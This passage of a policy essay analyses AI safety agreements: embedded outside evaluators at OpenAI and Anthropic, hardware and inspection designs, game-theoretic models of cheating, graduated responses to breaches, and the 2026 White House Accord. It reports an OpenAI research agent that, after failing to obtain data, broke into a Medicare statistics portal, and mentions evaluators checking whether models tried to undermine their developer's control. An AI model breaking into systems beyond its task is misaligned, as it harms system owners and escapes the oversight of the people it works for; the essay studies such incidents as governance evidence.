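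METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within that run, which should help it judge the run well. But examining that run would not reveal another that OpenAI had never mentioned. Finding undisclosed runs is the harder half of the task that Baker and colleagues describe.

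Employees could fill that gap if they were free to talk. NPR reported that an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list can approach Apollo's team, but the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

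CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about speaking to evaluators.

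#### Pay and independence

Like METR, Transluce takes no payment for its assessment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

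Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would not meet that standard. It may still do careful work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a nonprofit that takes no fee.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will publish some of its findings from OpenAI, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives a rival little reason to trust OpenAI's promises.

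#### Publication and reporting

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew decided for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

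At OpenAI, Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. But a rival that fears OpenAI is secretly getting ahead will learn nothing about these internal models, which worry it most.

Detection lag lasts until the other members learn of a breach, so it includes any delay in reporting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But if evaluators find that the developer has broken a promise, the delay only gives the developer more time to benefit from the breach. An agreement could allow time for repairs and still require the evaluator to tell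 the other members within days whether the developer has kept each promise.

Temporary visits also leave gaps. Suppose an evaluator makes two evenly spaced six-week visits to a developer each year. A breach that begins just after one visit can run for 20 weeks, or about 4.6 months, before the next visit starts. At a discount factor of 0.85, an agreement can withstand only 4.3 months of undetected breach. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic avoids these gaps while it lasts.

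None of these arrangements yet checks a joint promise of restraint, because the two companies have not made one. Evaluators mostly examine claims about safety, such as the claim Apollo is testing that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine the company's control during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this method, in which the developer makes specific claims and the evaluator tries to confirm or disprove them. The method could also be used to check a pause, if the developer claimed that it had trained no model above a stated size since a certain date.

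### What inspection costs the inspected

Some secrecy is legitimate. Reuters' sources said companies feared that embedded staff could carry their methods to a rival, and were discussing two precautions. One was to have company employees watch evaluators as they work, which might discourage employees from reporting problems. The other was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make it harder for one evaluator to compare developers, and might leave it more dependent on a single company.

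An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Both incidents seem minor, but a developer could reasonably ask for strong security before letting an evaluator take notes away.

States have more to fear from inspection than companies do. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures, a model's code and weights could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A government that meant to keep the agreement could therefore still refuse to let outsiders see model weights, so China's refusal is not good evidence that it intends to cheat. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military sites, so that inspectors can visit the data centres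 without seeing the military sites.

Inspection costs make an agreement less attractive. Suppose inspection costs each member 0.5 a month for as long as the agreement lasts, even if the member is secretly cheating. In the earlier example, *T* falls to 4.5 and *R* to 2.5, while *P* stays at 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, the tolerable lag falls from 13.5 months to 10.9. An inspection system that costs this much but takes a year to find breaches would do more harm than good.

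### Designs that reveal compliance and little else

Inspections can expose fewer secrets if the inspectors learn only whether the member has complied. For example, when they repeat a sample of jobs in a trusted data centre, the machines there could report only whether the results match the log, so the inspectors would never see the code. Sealed computing could similarly let an evaluator run secret test questions on a secret model without either side getting a copy of the other's material.

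A simpler method is to restrict communication between groups of chips, because training needs far more of it than answering questions does. While a model is training, its chips keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to its parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, one full exchange comes to two terabytes, while a page of text is only a few kilobytes. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer users' questions in text but could not easily combine for a large training run.

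The inspectors would need cameras and access to the building, but no code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective methods if governments need one soon. However, the limits on communication could slow legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could get around them.

Secure processors attached to the chips could also record what each chip does and compare it with the log. Each processor and chip would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. But each side may suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They also suggest sending a random sample of finished devices for detailed tests. If one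 in a thousand devices were sampled, there would be a 63 percent chance of testing at least one device from a sabotaged batch of 1,000.

Verification equipment can also give governments new powers over people who use AI. Baker and colleagues would limit the equipment to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any use of it for enforcement. These limits would make the equipment easier for members to accept, but small violations would escape notice.

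All these designs need work before a crisis. Until that work is done, inspectors will have to see more information than they need. A company and an evaluator it chose can agree to this more easily than the United States and China can.

### Whether cheating would bring only a small lead

Aarne and Petrie argue that agreements based on verification can be stable even if the race has a winner who keeps the prize. Their model has two blocs and sets the value of the agreement to each at 1. Winning the race is worth *V*, and losing it is worth nothing. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *c*, which is also worth nothing. If the first bloc to cheat would win with probability *w*, provided there is no catastrophe, it keeps the agreement as long as:

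*V*(1 − *c*)*w* < 1

If *V* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if *w* is above 74 percent. Quick detection keeps *w* close to one-half, because the other bloc starts racing almost at once. A bloc caught cheating therefore gives up the agreement for only a small lead.

The result depends heavily on what each government believes. If a government values victory at 2, the limit falls to 56 percent. If it also thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 2 percent, the limit is 51 percent, and even a tiny lead would tempt it to cheat. Above a certain chance of catastrophe, no lead makes cheating worthwhile. The paper gives this threshold as 1/*V*, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/*V*, or one-third when *V* is 1.5.

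The model also assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie accept is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3 in the first example, the limit would fall from 74 to 68 percent. That is well above one-half, so the argument still holds as long as governments take the danger seriously and don't value victory too highly.

The main alternative to verification is to build the rules into the chips, so that they block forbidden work. No member could then leave the agreement suddenly without new chips or a way to defeat the controls. But if one bloc secretly defeated the controls, the other bloc's chips would still be restricted when it discovered the breach, and the cheating bloc could build up a long lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

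One objection to verification is that it leaves every member with chips it could turn to forbidden work overnight. If one member quits the agreement, the rest may follow, and they would all race with more computing power than they had when the agreement began. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang". They reply that if such a race would be more dangerous, members have more reason not to start it.

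That reply works against a calculated breach but is much weaker against a false alarm or a new government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, because neither involves a decision to accept the risk. It also doesn't help if a few hours of unrestricted work could bring a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie found that implausible in 2025, but members would have to keep reviewing that finding as models improve.

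A member has less reason to leave suddenly if it would have no head start over the others. Members should therefore check one another's chip stocks even while nobody is breaking the rules, since a bloc with far more chips could leave openly and still expect to win. Limits on the connections between chips would also help. To remove them, a member would have to rewire its data centres in view of the inspectors' cameras, so the others could begin to prepare before its first training run.

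## Responding to a breach, revising the terms and leaving

The simplest response to a breach is for every member to abandon the agreement at once and for good. The earlier calculation of how long a breach can last assumed this response. It is the harshest response that two equal developers can impose on each other, and it works badly when the evidence of a breach may be wrong.

### False alarms

Suppose an agreement has six members, and each has a 5 percent chance of facing a false accusation in any given year. If the accusations are independent, at least one occurs in 26 percent of years and in 79 percent of five-year spans. An agreement that ended at the first accusation would last less than four years on average, even if no member cheated.

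Most accusations may be false even if the inspectors are good. Suppose 2 percent of members cheat in a given year, and the inspectors catch all of them but also wrongly accuse about 5 percent of the innocent members. For every two guilty members they accuse, they then accuse about five innocent ones.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels. The firms in their model see only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm produces too much, but also if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all produce for a fixed period as if there were no cartel, then hold back output again.

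No firm cheats in this model, and every firm knows that a low price only means demand was weak. They still carry out the punishment, because if they ignored low prices, each firm could produce too much and blame weak demand. Deterrence therefore requires some undeserved punishment, but the firms can reduce it by producing slightly more in normal times. This weakens the temptation to cheat, so they can punish less often or for less time.

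An AI agreement has an advantage over this cartel because inspectors can usually tell which developer's records look wrong. The other members can then penalise that developer and keep restraining themselves. The cartel's firms cannot single out a suspect because they all sell the same product at one price.

### How long a punishment should last

In the earlier example, two developers each got 3 a month if both restrained themselves, 1 if both raced, and 5 from racing in secret. Suppose the monthly discount factor is 0.95 and a breach runs for six months before the other developer discovers it. The cheating developer gains an extra 2 a month, worth about 10.6 in total when discounted to the start of the breach. Nine months of racing afterwards would cancel that gain. If the accusation was false, each developer would lose about 15 over those nine months, compared with 40 if the agreement collapsed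 permanently.

A limited punishment fails if the cheat keeps a lasting lead. Before the others return to restraint, the cheat would have to give up what it gained, perhaps by deleting the model or withholding it until they catch up. Even then, it would keep what its researchers had learned.

Patience also does well in experiments. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In most versions, a computer reversed one move in eight at random, and players saw what their partner did but not what the partner had meant to do. Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players cooperated 63 to 77 percent of the time immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. The successful strategies did not retaliate at the first defection, and many returned to cooperation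 after punishing a partner.

However, in the version where cooperation brought the smallest gains, players who always defected earned the most. The theoretical paper *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly finds that others can exploit a forgiving player when cooperation is worth little. Members can therefore safely be patient with a partner that clearly gains from the agreement, but not with one that would rather race.

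In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) ran a similar experiment but told players what their partners had intended. Cooperation rose to the level seen in games without errors, and more than two-thirds of the players used strategies that ignored accidental outcomes. Inspectors can never see intentions so clearly, but a developer's instructions to its staff and its records from before the incident are useful evidence. It is worth delaying a response somewhat to find out why a breach happened.

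The member at fault can also help restore cooperation. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that a "contrite" strategy does this especially quickly if the other players have also adapted to errors. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. A developer could do the same by reporting its own lapse and accepting a modest penalty.

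### A ladder of responses

Members can act quickly on weak evidence if the first response does little harm to an innocent party. They can reserve severe penalties for confirmed breaches. The table sets out one possible sequence of responses, with invented time limits.

| Step | What happens | Time limit | What the accused member loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | The member explains the evidence in writing | 5 days | Almost nothing |
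| Inspection | An evaluator checks records and interviews staff, while the suspected work stops | 20 days | Some time and secrecy |
| Finding | A neutral panel decides whether the member broke a promise, and whether it meant to | 15 days | Its reputation, if the panel finds a breach |
| Loss of a benefit | The member loses part of its deposit, or access to shared incident reports | Until it repairs the breach | Something it values but can do without |
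| Suspension | The member loses its vote and every benefit, but inspections continue | The panel reviews it every 90 days | Most of what membership is worth |

Each check removes some false accusations. Suppose the inspection clears 80 percent of innocent members and confirms 90 percent of guilty ones, and the panel does equally well with the remaining cases. A member's yearly chance of a wrongful penalty falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. The chance that at least one of six members is wrongly penalized within five years falls from 79 percent to about 6 percent. However, about a fifth of the guilty members escape. The calculation assumes that the panel examines the evidence for itself, since a panel that trusted the inspector's report would repeat the inspector's mistakes.

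The first three steps take 40 days, which count towards the detection lag. At a discount factor of 0.85, the earlier agreement could withstand a breach lasting at most 4.3 months, so the first warning would have to come within about three months. Members may need to skip steps in an emergency, but the panel should then review the decision within days.

Members should choose the panel before any dispute, and the accused should not have a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state that breaks its nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. An agreement that included the United States and China would have the same weakness if penalties needed both countries' consent.

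Suspension can backfire if it releases a developer from its duties, since a developer that wanted to race would welcome that. A suspended member should therefore lose its rights but keep its obligations. It might still refuse to admit inspectors, so the deposit or the supply of chips has to be valuable enough to make it let them in.

A public regulator could impose the upper steps more easily. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs called for a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the proposals, which the government would still have to turn into law. A regulator with these powers could stop one developer without asking its rivals to abandon their own restraint.

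### Honest failures and deliberate breaches

Where members should start on the ladder depends on why parties break their promises. In their 1993 article *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time a country needs to change how its people and companies behave. They preferred reporting, discussion and practical help to sanctions, which governments seldom use and which often hurt the country imposing them.

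George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states may comply mainly because many treaties require little of them. An agreement that requires more creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger penalties.

The reply is persuasive for a joint pause, where a developer could gain billions from a breach. The Chayes view fits reporting and inspection better, because these duties cost less and their wording is new. A developer may honestly not know whether an agent that guesses a password during a test has caused a "serious incident". Members should settle that question before they punish anyone.

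Members can also combine help with pressure. In 1995, Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals on time. They supported international funding for the phase-out, but also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. In an AI agreement, a small developer that failed a security check could receive engineers and a new deadline. If it refused the engineers, the other members would have more reason to suspect that it did not want to comply.

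### The Medicare incident

Escalating responses to a breach depend on somebody reporting the problem. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026, so the case shows what one developer did when reporting was voluntary.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, and then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It opened non-public files there, but OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time, but it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach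 occurred.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
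| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for tips from the public. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

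A rule that required OpenAI to give notice within 48 hours of the discovery would have brought the notice forward by 27 days, about a third of the total delay. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company had noticed. A reporting duty therefore also needs a deadline for the developer to review what its agents have done. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

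That was much faster, but it was one case in the middle of a scandal. Ordinarily, a developer can have very little incentive to report an incident. Suppose it would lose 50 if someone else exposed a hidden incident, but 10 if it reported the incident itself. It gains by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. If it would lose only 2 by reporting, that threshold falls to 4 percent. Getting developers to report incidents that would otherwise stay hidden therefore requires both a light penalty for honest reports and evaluators who might find the incidents themselves.

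After the hearing, the government moved towards a legal duty. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise developers for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks. The government also agreed to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

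The recommendation on reporting was more cautious than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation as advising the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government had not yet said what the limit would be. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police told the inquiry they had not opened a criminal investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

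The parliamentary committee's final report then recommended clear reporting deadlines and embedded evaluators. It also recommended barring regulators from penalising a company using information it must disclose to certain authorities, though they could still investigate independently. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary dated 2 December by the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that none of these recommendations had yet changed the law. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

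The released messages also show that the recipient of a warning may want secrecy. The Medicare agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual consent. A short delay can protect a system while engineers repair it, but a government may also want time to prepare for embarrassing headlines. An agreement should therefore set a publication date that neither side can postpone alone. It should also name a contact available at all hours and require the sender to keep trying until that person replies.

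### When one member is growing stronger

An agreement can also fail without a breach, when its terms no longer suit a member that has become more powerful. In 1995, James Fearon argued that this problem can cause wars. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. Its rival may therefore attack while it still can. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that the danger comes from large, fast shifts in power, because the rising state cannot offer enough today to make up for what its rival expects to lose.

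Suppose an agreement between developers A and B is worth 100 a month, which they split equally, and that A's outside option is worth 10 a month at the signing and doubles every four months. The option is worth 20 a month after four months, 40 after eight and 80 after twelve, so it grows eightfold between annual reviews. It passes A's share of 50 after a little over nine months, which gives A a reason to leave almost three months before the review.

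If the members met every four months instead, they could foresee the problem at the eight-month review. They could then raise A's share to 80 and give B 20. B would still do better than by leaving, if by then it could get only 10 alone.

However, B can foresee this on the day of the signing. Suppose what A could get by leaving stops growing at 80 a month. Over two years, B then expects 50 a month for eight months and 20 a month for sixteen, or 720 in total. If B is ahead today and could secure 45 a month by racing at once, it would get 1,080. B would therefore race, even if that left A with only 10 a month and reduced their combined total from 2,400 to 1,320. A could promise to keep the equal split for two years, which would give B 1,200, but B would not believe this because after a year A could get 80 a month by leaving.

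A can solve the problem by paying B more than 360 at the signing. After paying 360, A would still have 1,320, compared with 240 if B raced. The payment has to come early because a promise to share the gains later is no more credible than the promise it replaces. If A has too little to pay at the signing, the agreement may fail even though both developers would be better off with it.

A short term keeps an agreement up to date, but members then spend more time bargaining and have less reason to invest in it. They could instead keep a longer term and require an early review after an event that an evaluator can confirm, such as a member doubling its computing capacity, a model passing an agreed capability test or a new government taking office. Existing obligations should stay in force during the review so that a member can't call one simply to escape them.

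Payments between rivals raise legal problems, and a share in a competitor's profits may reduce competition. Members could instead share safety research and computing time, or put money into a trust that pays everyone if one of them pulls far ahead. States have more freedom to trade chips, energy and market access. The gains must go to the members that expect to fall behind, because they have the strongest reason to race now.

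### Notice and the right to leave

Arms treaties usually let members leave, but only after a waiting period and with a stated reason.

| Treaty | Notice | Reason required | A case of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events that threaten the state's supreme interests | North Korea announced its exit in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and announced it again in 2003 |
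| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The same | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 6 months | The same | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months, or until the end of an armed conflict the state is fighting | A full explanation | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 and left in December |

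A state's stated reason for leaving rarely prevents its exit, because the state judges for itself whether its interests are in danger. But the other members can respond to that reason and may be able to fix the problem. North Korea's first announcement that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty led to talks with the United States, and it stayed in the treaty for almost ten more years. It kept working on nuclear weapons during some of that time, so a state that delays its exit may still be breaking the terms.

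Notice of withdrawal gives the other members time to prepare, but its value depends on how fast the technology moves. If A's outside option doubles every four months, it almost triples during a six-month notice period. The notice period should be at least as long as the others need to respond. If they would need three months to restart their own training, a month's notice would give the departing member a two-month lead. All duties and inspections should continue until the notice period ends, and the member should forfeit its deposit if it leaves early.

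Alliances often end for reasons that a review could have detected. In a 2007 study, Leeds and Burcu Savun found that states were more likely to break off an alliance before its agreed end when a member's power or political institutions changed, much as Leeds had found for broken promises in wartime. A new alliance with an outside state also made an early end more likely. A developer's separate deal with a government would therefore be another sensible trigger for a review, although nobody has tested whether such deals predict exits from AI agreements.

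Easy exit attracts members that are unsure whether they will gain or lose from an agreement. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 70 percent chance of gaining 2 units a year from membership and a 30 percent chance of losing 6. If it had to stay for five years, it would lose 2 units on average, so it would refuse to join. If it could leave after one bad year, it would gain 5.2 on average. An incident-reporting scheme could therefore offer exit at short notice, because when a member leaves, the others lose little except its future reports.

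When the first party to leave an agreement gains a lead over those that stay, making exit easy encourages parties to leave. If developers could quit a joint pause with a week's notice, each would worry constantly that a rival was about to leave. As in the assurance game, a rumour could then end the pause even if everyone preferred to continue. A pause therefore needs a longer notice period, as well as a fixed end date so that nobody has to accept it indefinitely.

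Members should also agree in advance what a departing party may keep. A developer could collect its rivals' incident reports for two years and leave just before it had to restrain itself. It would still know what the reports said, but the contract can bind it to secrecy after it leaves and let the other members recover shared equipment. A state that received chips as a benefit of membership is a harder case, because its partners could not easily get the chips back. They could lease the chips instead of selling them, or deliver them in small batches, so that the state would always have more to lose by leaving.

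## Assessing four existing agreements

High compliance may show only that an agreement requires little of its members, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned in their 1996 reply to the Chayeses, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They call an agreement deep if its members behave very differently than they would have without it.

Suppose ten developers would each test a new model for five weeks before release, even without an agreement. A pact that requires four weeks of testing would get perfect compliance but change nothing. If a stricter pact requires twelve weeks and only six developers keep it, those six test for seven weeks longer than they otherwise would, which raises the average across all ten by 4.2 weeks. The stricter pact does more good with only 60 percent compliance, but it may not last, because the six could lose customers to the four that break it.

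Nobody can observe what a member would have done without an agreement, so an assessor can instead compare the member's conduct before and after it signed, and compare members with similar companies that stayed out. Refusals are also useful evidence, because a company that turns down an agreement probably expects it to be burdensome. For each of the four agreements below, the assessor should also ask what a member gains by staying, what support it owes, what it would lose by breaching the agreement, how the others would find out about a breach, what they could do about it, and how a member can leave.

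### The White House Accord

The Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a single page. It has 308 words, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, did not, nor did any foreign company.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control, which work like this:

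1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
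4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from these teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Every report in this system goes to the company's own board. No layer requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government or the other signatories. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the audits but wants the auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* His change would help with detection, because the other signatories cannot respond to a breach that only the offending company's board knows about.

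The Accord's wording is also weak. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a critique in Homeland Security News Wire, is by someone who negotiated agreements for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The critic writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could prove such a statement false. The Accord uses "will" only in a promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

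This reading is slightly too harsh, because the signatories also state that their companies "are committed to doing this". The larger problem is that the commitment is vague. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, points out that the Accord does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how to measure them. A company could monitor its models badly and still claim that its controls were robust. The promise to meet and set standards is clearer, but Crowell & Moring warn that it may raise competition concerns.

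The White House presents the Accord as a form of self-regulation. President Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the parties seem to disagree about what should come next. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts Amodei, who called the Accord only "a start", with the presidential adviser David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord's text is compatible with both views, since it says that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time".

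A company that signed to avoid regulation has a reason to stay in the agreement and comply as long as a scandal could persuade Congress to act. That reason disappears if legislation looks impossible, and it is weak if Congress is certain to legislate whatever the companies do.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thinks the companies' biggest incentive is public trust. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), he argues that people will use AI more readily if they believe it is safe. In a September survey cited by The News International, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm. However, much of this trust is in the industry as a whole. If five companies submit to careful audits and the public worries less about AI in general, the sixth benefits without doing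 the same. Publishing each auditor's findings would reduce this free-riding, because customers could tell the companies apart.

A breach would bring no automatic penalty. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the Accord creates no fines, supervising agency or certification process. Mehta sees a deception case by the Federal Trade Commission as the main means of enforcement, though such cases are difficult when a promise is vague. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, the task force the president created in October, so he may hear early about a company that has fallen behind on its commitments. But the task force is also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI, and its leaders may not want to embarrass the country's best-known developers.

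Sacks argued that existing security laws would punish companies for neglect, and safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after someone is harmed. The threat of punishment can make a company more careful in advance, but only if the company expects investigators to trace the harm to it. When an AI agent causes harm, even the developer may take weeks to discover what happened.

Critics also doubt that companies can set their own standards. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety on their own terms and face no consequences for a breach. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law" and that the time between generations of models is now "measured in weeks". At that pace, a company may replace a model before an auditor could finish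 a three-month audit of it.

The audits may still improve on the White House pledges of 2023. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies have now committed to embedding outside experts who can raise the alarm. But the Accord asks a company only to "partner with" an auditor or evaluator, and a short visit might satisfy that. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that officials had recognised even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough.

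The Accord's effect depends on the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators employee-like access 17 days before the signing, so the third layer provides for less access than they had already promised. It could change more for the other four companies. The six have no obligation to support one another, and the Accord has no procedure for leaving. A company could announce its withdrawal, or remain a signatory and do less.

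### The milestones for the Accord

On 3 December, members of the president's AI task force met the companies and set dates for some of the work. The table follows the White House statement as quoted by CNA (2026) and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which quotes more of the statement on technical controls. The last two columns apply the earlier advice on writing a clear promise.

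| What the companies agreed to do | Date | What would be a clear breach | What would be hard to call a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | There is no team | The company gives an existing team a new name |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | There is no contract | The auditor may examine only one narrow question |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | There is no announcement | The timeline runs for several years |
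| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | There are no standards | The standards are very low, or secret |
| "Will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The company never tried to arrange a meeting | The committee meets a month late |

These dates make the Accord easier to judge, but their order is odd because a company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards. The auditor can start by identifying existing controls, but will have no agreed standard for judging them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not set a single testing method either.

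The technical controls are supposed to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways, the failure that alarmed the public in the summer. But the companies only have to announce a roadmap for these controls, and no milestone sets a date for putting them into operation. A company could therefore meet every milestone by the end of January without installing any new controls.

Anthropic and OpenAI could meet the audit deadline with the evaluators they already have. If both announce on 31 December that they have an outside auditor, they will have complied, but their behaviour will have changed very little since November.

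Outsiders can check the announcement, but they may have to rely on the companies for the rest. The task force's report is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after the president announced the task force's creation on 4 October and one day after the last milestone. The report would be a natural place to list which companies complied. The companies should also name their auditors and repeat the dates on their websites, where customers will see them.

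Later events will be more informative than these deadlines. For example, shortly before a profitable release, an auditor might find that a control does not work. If the company delays the release and publishes the reason, the Accord will have some depth even though its text is weak.

### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

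The governments described the talks in separate statements and used different names for them. Axios reported that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement of 26 September, according to The Express Tribune, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The separate statements matter more than the names, because they give the two sides no common text to consult if they later disagree about which incidents they must report.

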